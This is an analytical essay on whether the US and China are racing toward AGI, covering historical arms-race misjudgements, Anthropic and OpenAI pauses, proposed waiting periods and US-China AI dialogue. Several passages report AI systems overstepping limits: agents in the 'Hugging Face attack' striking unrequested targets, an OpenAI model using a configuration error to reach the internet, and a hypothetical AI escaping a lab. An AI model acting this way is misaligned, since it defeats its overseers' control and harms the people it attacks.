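Xi's appeal is weak evidence that China would stop. A country that is behind has reason to want the country ahead to slow down, whether it fears AI or only wants time to catch up. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, says China has ordered few of the advanced Nvidia chips it could buy under licence because it is trying to build its own supply. That supply would help China if it planned to race, but also if it only expected tighter American export controls, which came that month.

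The evidence that companies are racing to build AGI is therefore stronger than the evidence that governments are. The American government encourages its companies to go faster and wants them to stay ahead of China's. China's government wants a strong AI industry, but these sources don't show that it has organised a rapid effort to build AGI.

### A capability for overriding others

Some Americans have openly recommended seeking power over other countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote about a "decisive economic and military advantage" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, suggested that a coalition of democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and then share the benefits with countries that supported it.

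Mateusz breaks the case for such a race into four claims:

1. AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to get one first.
3. The United States could get one soon enough to justify the cost.
4. Trying would still be its best option after its rivals had responded.

Critics usually attack the last claim, arguing that an American project might provoke China into starting its own or attacking first. Mateusz also doubts that the United States could gain such an advantage soon. Besides Afghanistan, he cites the American failures in Vietnam and Iraq. The United States is not nearly as far ahead of China as it was of those countries.

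The doubt matters because a country could race for a DSA and end up with something less, such as enough strength to win a war against all its main rivals, but only with heavy losses. Mateusz finds that supporters of racing seldom explain how the country would then secure its values for the long term. If neither side gained even that much, both might end up with more dangerous weapons and in a standoff like the Cold War.

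Arbel and Tokson think the only lasting way to win a military AI race would be to disable the competitor permanently. The winner would have to conquer its competitor, destroy the competitor's ability to do AI research and keep watching it, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. This would be much like a pivotal act against an unwilling nuclear power. Arbel and Tokson argue that officials who want this should say so openly, but suspect officials may not have thought that far ahead.

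The Action Plan's phrase "global dominance" could mean this, but the reasons it gives are standards, economic benefits and military strength. Trump's reported remark that "whoever wins AI wins" is no clearer.

Secrecy would be a better sign of a race to be first. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. AI companies keep their best methods and unreleased models secret, but they also sell access to very capable systems. OpenAI has even published measurements of its progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, although its chief scientist admitted that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood.

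A secret government project could exist without leaving much public evidence, so this openness can't rule one out. But it does suggest that the leading companies and their governments are unlikely to already see today's models as the means of taking control of the world. Their view could change quickly if a model gave its owner a large military advantage. A company that had joined the race only for revenue might then be able to dominate its rivals without having planned to.

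### When the other side was not racing

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler. German scientists had discovered fission, and it seemed that Germany could stay ahead. In August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, who approved the programme in October 1941.

Germany decided against a similar effort in June 1942. *Are you really in a race?*, a post that compares the Manhattan Project with the competition for AGI, gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The country needed its scarce materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

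The Americans carried on. They achieved their first chain reaction in December 1942, six months after the German decision, and dropped the bombs on Japan three months after Germany surrendered. *Are you really in a race?* concludes that the scientists' campaign mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, international control might have been easier to negotiate.

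Nobody can check that history. The Americans also had reason to fear a German bomb in 1941, since Germany did not decide against a full-scale program until eight months after Roosevelt decided to pursue one. Their mistake was to keep racing without finding out whether Germany still was.

The missile race that followed Khrushchev's boasts rested on a similar mistake. The US Air Force and the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1961, but it had four. Earlier in the 1950s the United States had built more than 2,500 bombers, partly because it overestimated the Soviet fleet, whose main long-range model never reached 100 aircraft. The Soviet Union, in turn, wrongly assumed that the United States would break the treaty banning biological weapons, and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after the Americans had destroyed their own weapons.

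These cases were chosen because the fears were mistaken, so they can't show how often such fears are wrong. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The United States expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four.

China's position also differs from wartime Germany's, because Chinese companies already have models only months behind the best American ones. But the Chinese government's aims are uncertain. The United States could be right about how quickly Chinese AI is improving and still be wrong to think that China's government wants to use AI to dominate everyone else.

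A mistaken belief that a rival is racing could start a race. Arbel and Tokson warn of a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to the other. If the United States started a huge AGI project because it wrongly thought China had one, China would have good reason to start one too.

Success can also attract competitors, as Branwen warned. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spent extra time reasoning before it answered. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but the release showed that the approach was worth pursuing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

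The Manhattan Project used 0.4% of American economic output in its most expensive year. *Are you really in a race?* puts the same share of a recent American economy at about $84 billion. Anthropic raised almost that much in its flotation alone. Private companies can now pay for a sprint on that scale without waiting for a government to start one, so the absence of concentrated state funding is less reassuring than it would have been in 1942.

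### Could competitors slow down in 2026?

Amodei's September essay called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, which was unusual for the head of a leading company. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

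He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so the evaluators could check whether the company kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

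Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk supported the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. If companies did only that, they would have less reason to rush their products, but the race for AGI would continue where outsiders could not see it.

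Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. This suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted to slow down without losing the American lead and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, also supported tighter restrictions on China's access to chips.

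OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for several weeks after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed in late October, after tightening its security and cutting off internet access while those models train. The pause shows that a leading company can stop some of its work while its competitors continue. But OpenAI was responding to a fault in its own systems, and it restarted once it thought it had dealt with the fault.

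Anthropic's pause had no such trigger. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his view that this is a very substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

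Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The figure is small because Anthropic stopped one large training run while most of its research went on, so when the run begins, the company can use many of the improvements it finds in the meantime. Lifland's model may slightly underestimate the effect.

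Amodei and Lifland could therefore both be right. Six weeks may be a large part of the company's lead in releasing its next model, but may do little to delay the point at which AI becomes dangerous. That delay matters more for a pivotal act, because it determines how much extra time there is for safety work.

Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a compulsory wait before a company can use a new model to develop better ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland's median estimates are:

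| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Even the longer wait would provide less than the 9 months of safety work in the earlier worked example. If only American companies had to wait, a two-month delay would also use up a quarter to a half of a four-to-eight-month lead over China.

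Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's pause was much of a concession. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to start. It had also told investors about the delay in October, before presenting it to the public as an example of restraint. The delay is probably real, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risks, but its claimed length is harder to check. The evaluators who have begun working inside the company might be able to confirm it, if their access is as good as Amodei promises.

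A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Companies would need a shared measure to set a common limit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out a large gap in it. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had similar perplexity scores, because most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. A company could have respected a limit on perplexity throughout that period and still built a much more capable model. Companies also divide text into units differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

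The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, commits leading companies to develop safety standards and best practices. Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but he thinks only a law would make every company comply. His reasoning fits the models of racing, since a company risks less by waiting 60 days if its competitors must wait too.

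### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on less than the companies have proposed. In September they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Neither text mentions a limit on development.

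Bessent said in November that the countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He presented the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that a person should always be involved in launching a major military operation.

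These measures could reduce the danger of a mistaken attack. If an AI escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, for example, the incident channel would let the United States explain the attack before China took it for an act of war. But none of them gives a leader more time before its rival catches up.

Both governments also said they would go on competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries' data centres. Bessent argues in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

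Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much this matters. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

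Even Amodei's shorter delay would be hard for the United States to manage alone. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so slowing down by a year would normally use up the whole lead. They could slow down that much and stay ahead only if export controls lengthened their lead, China was advancing mainly by copying them, or China slowed down too.
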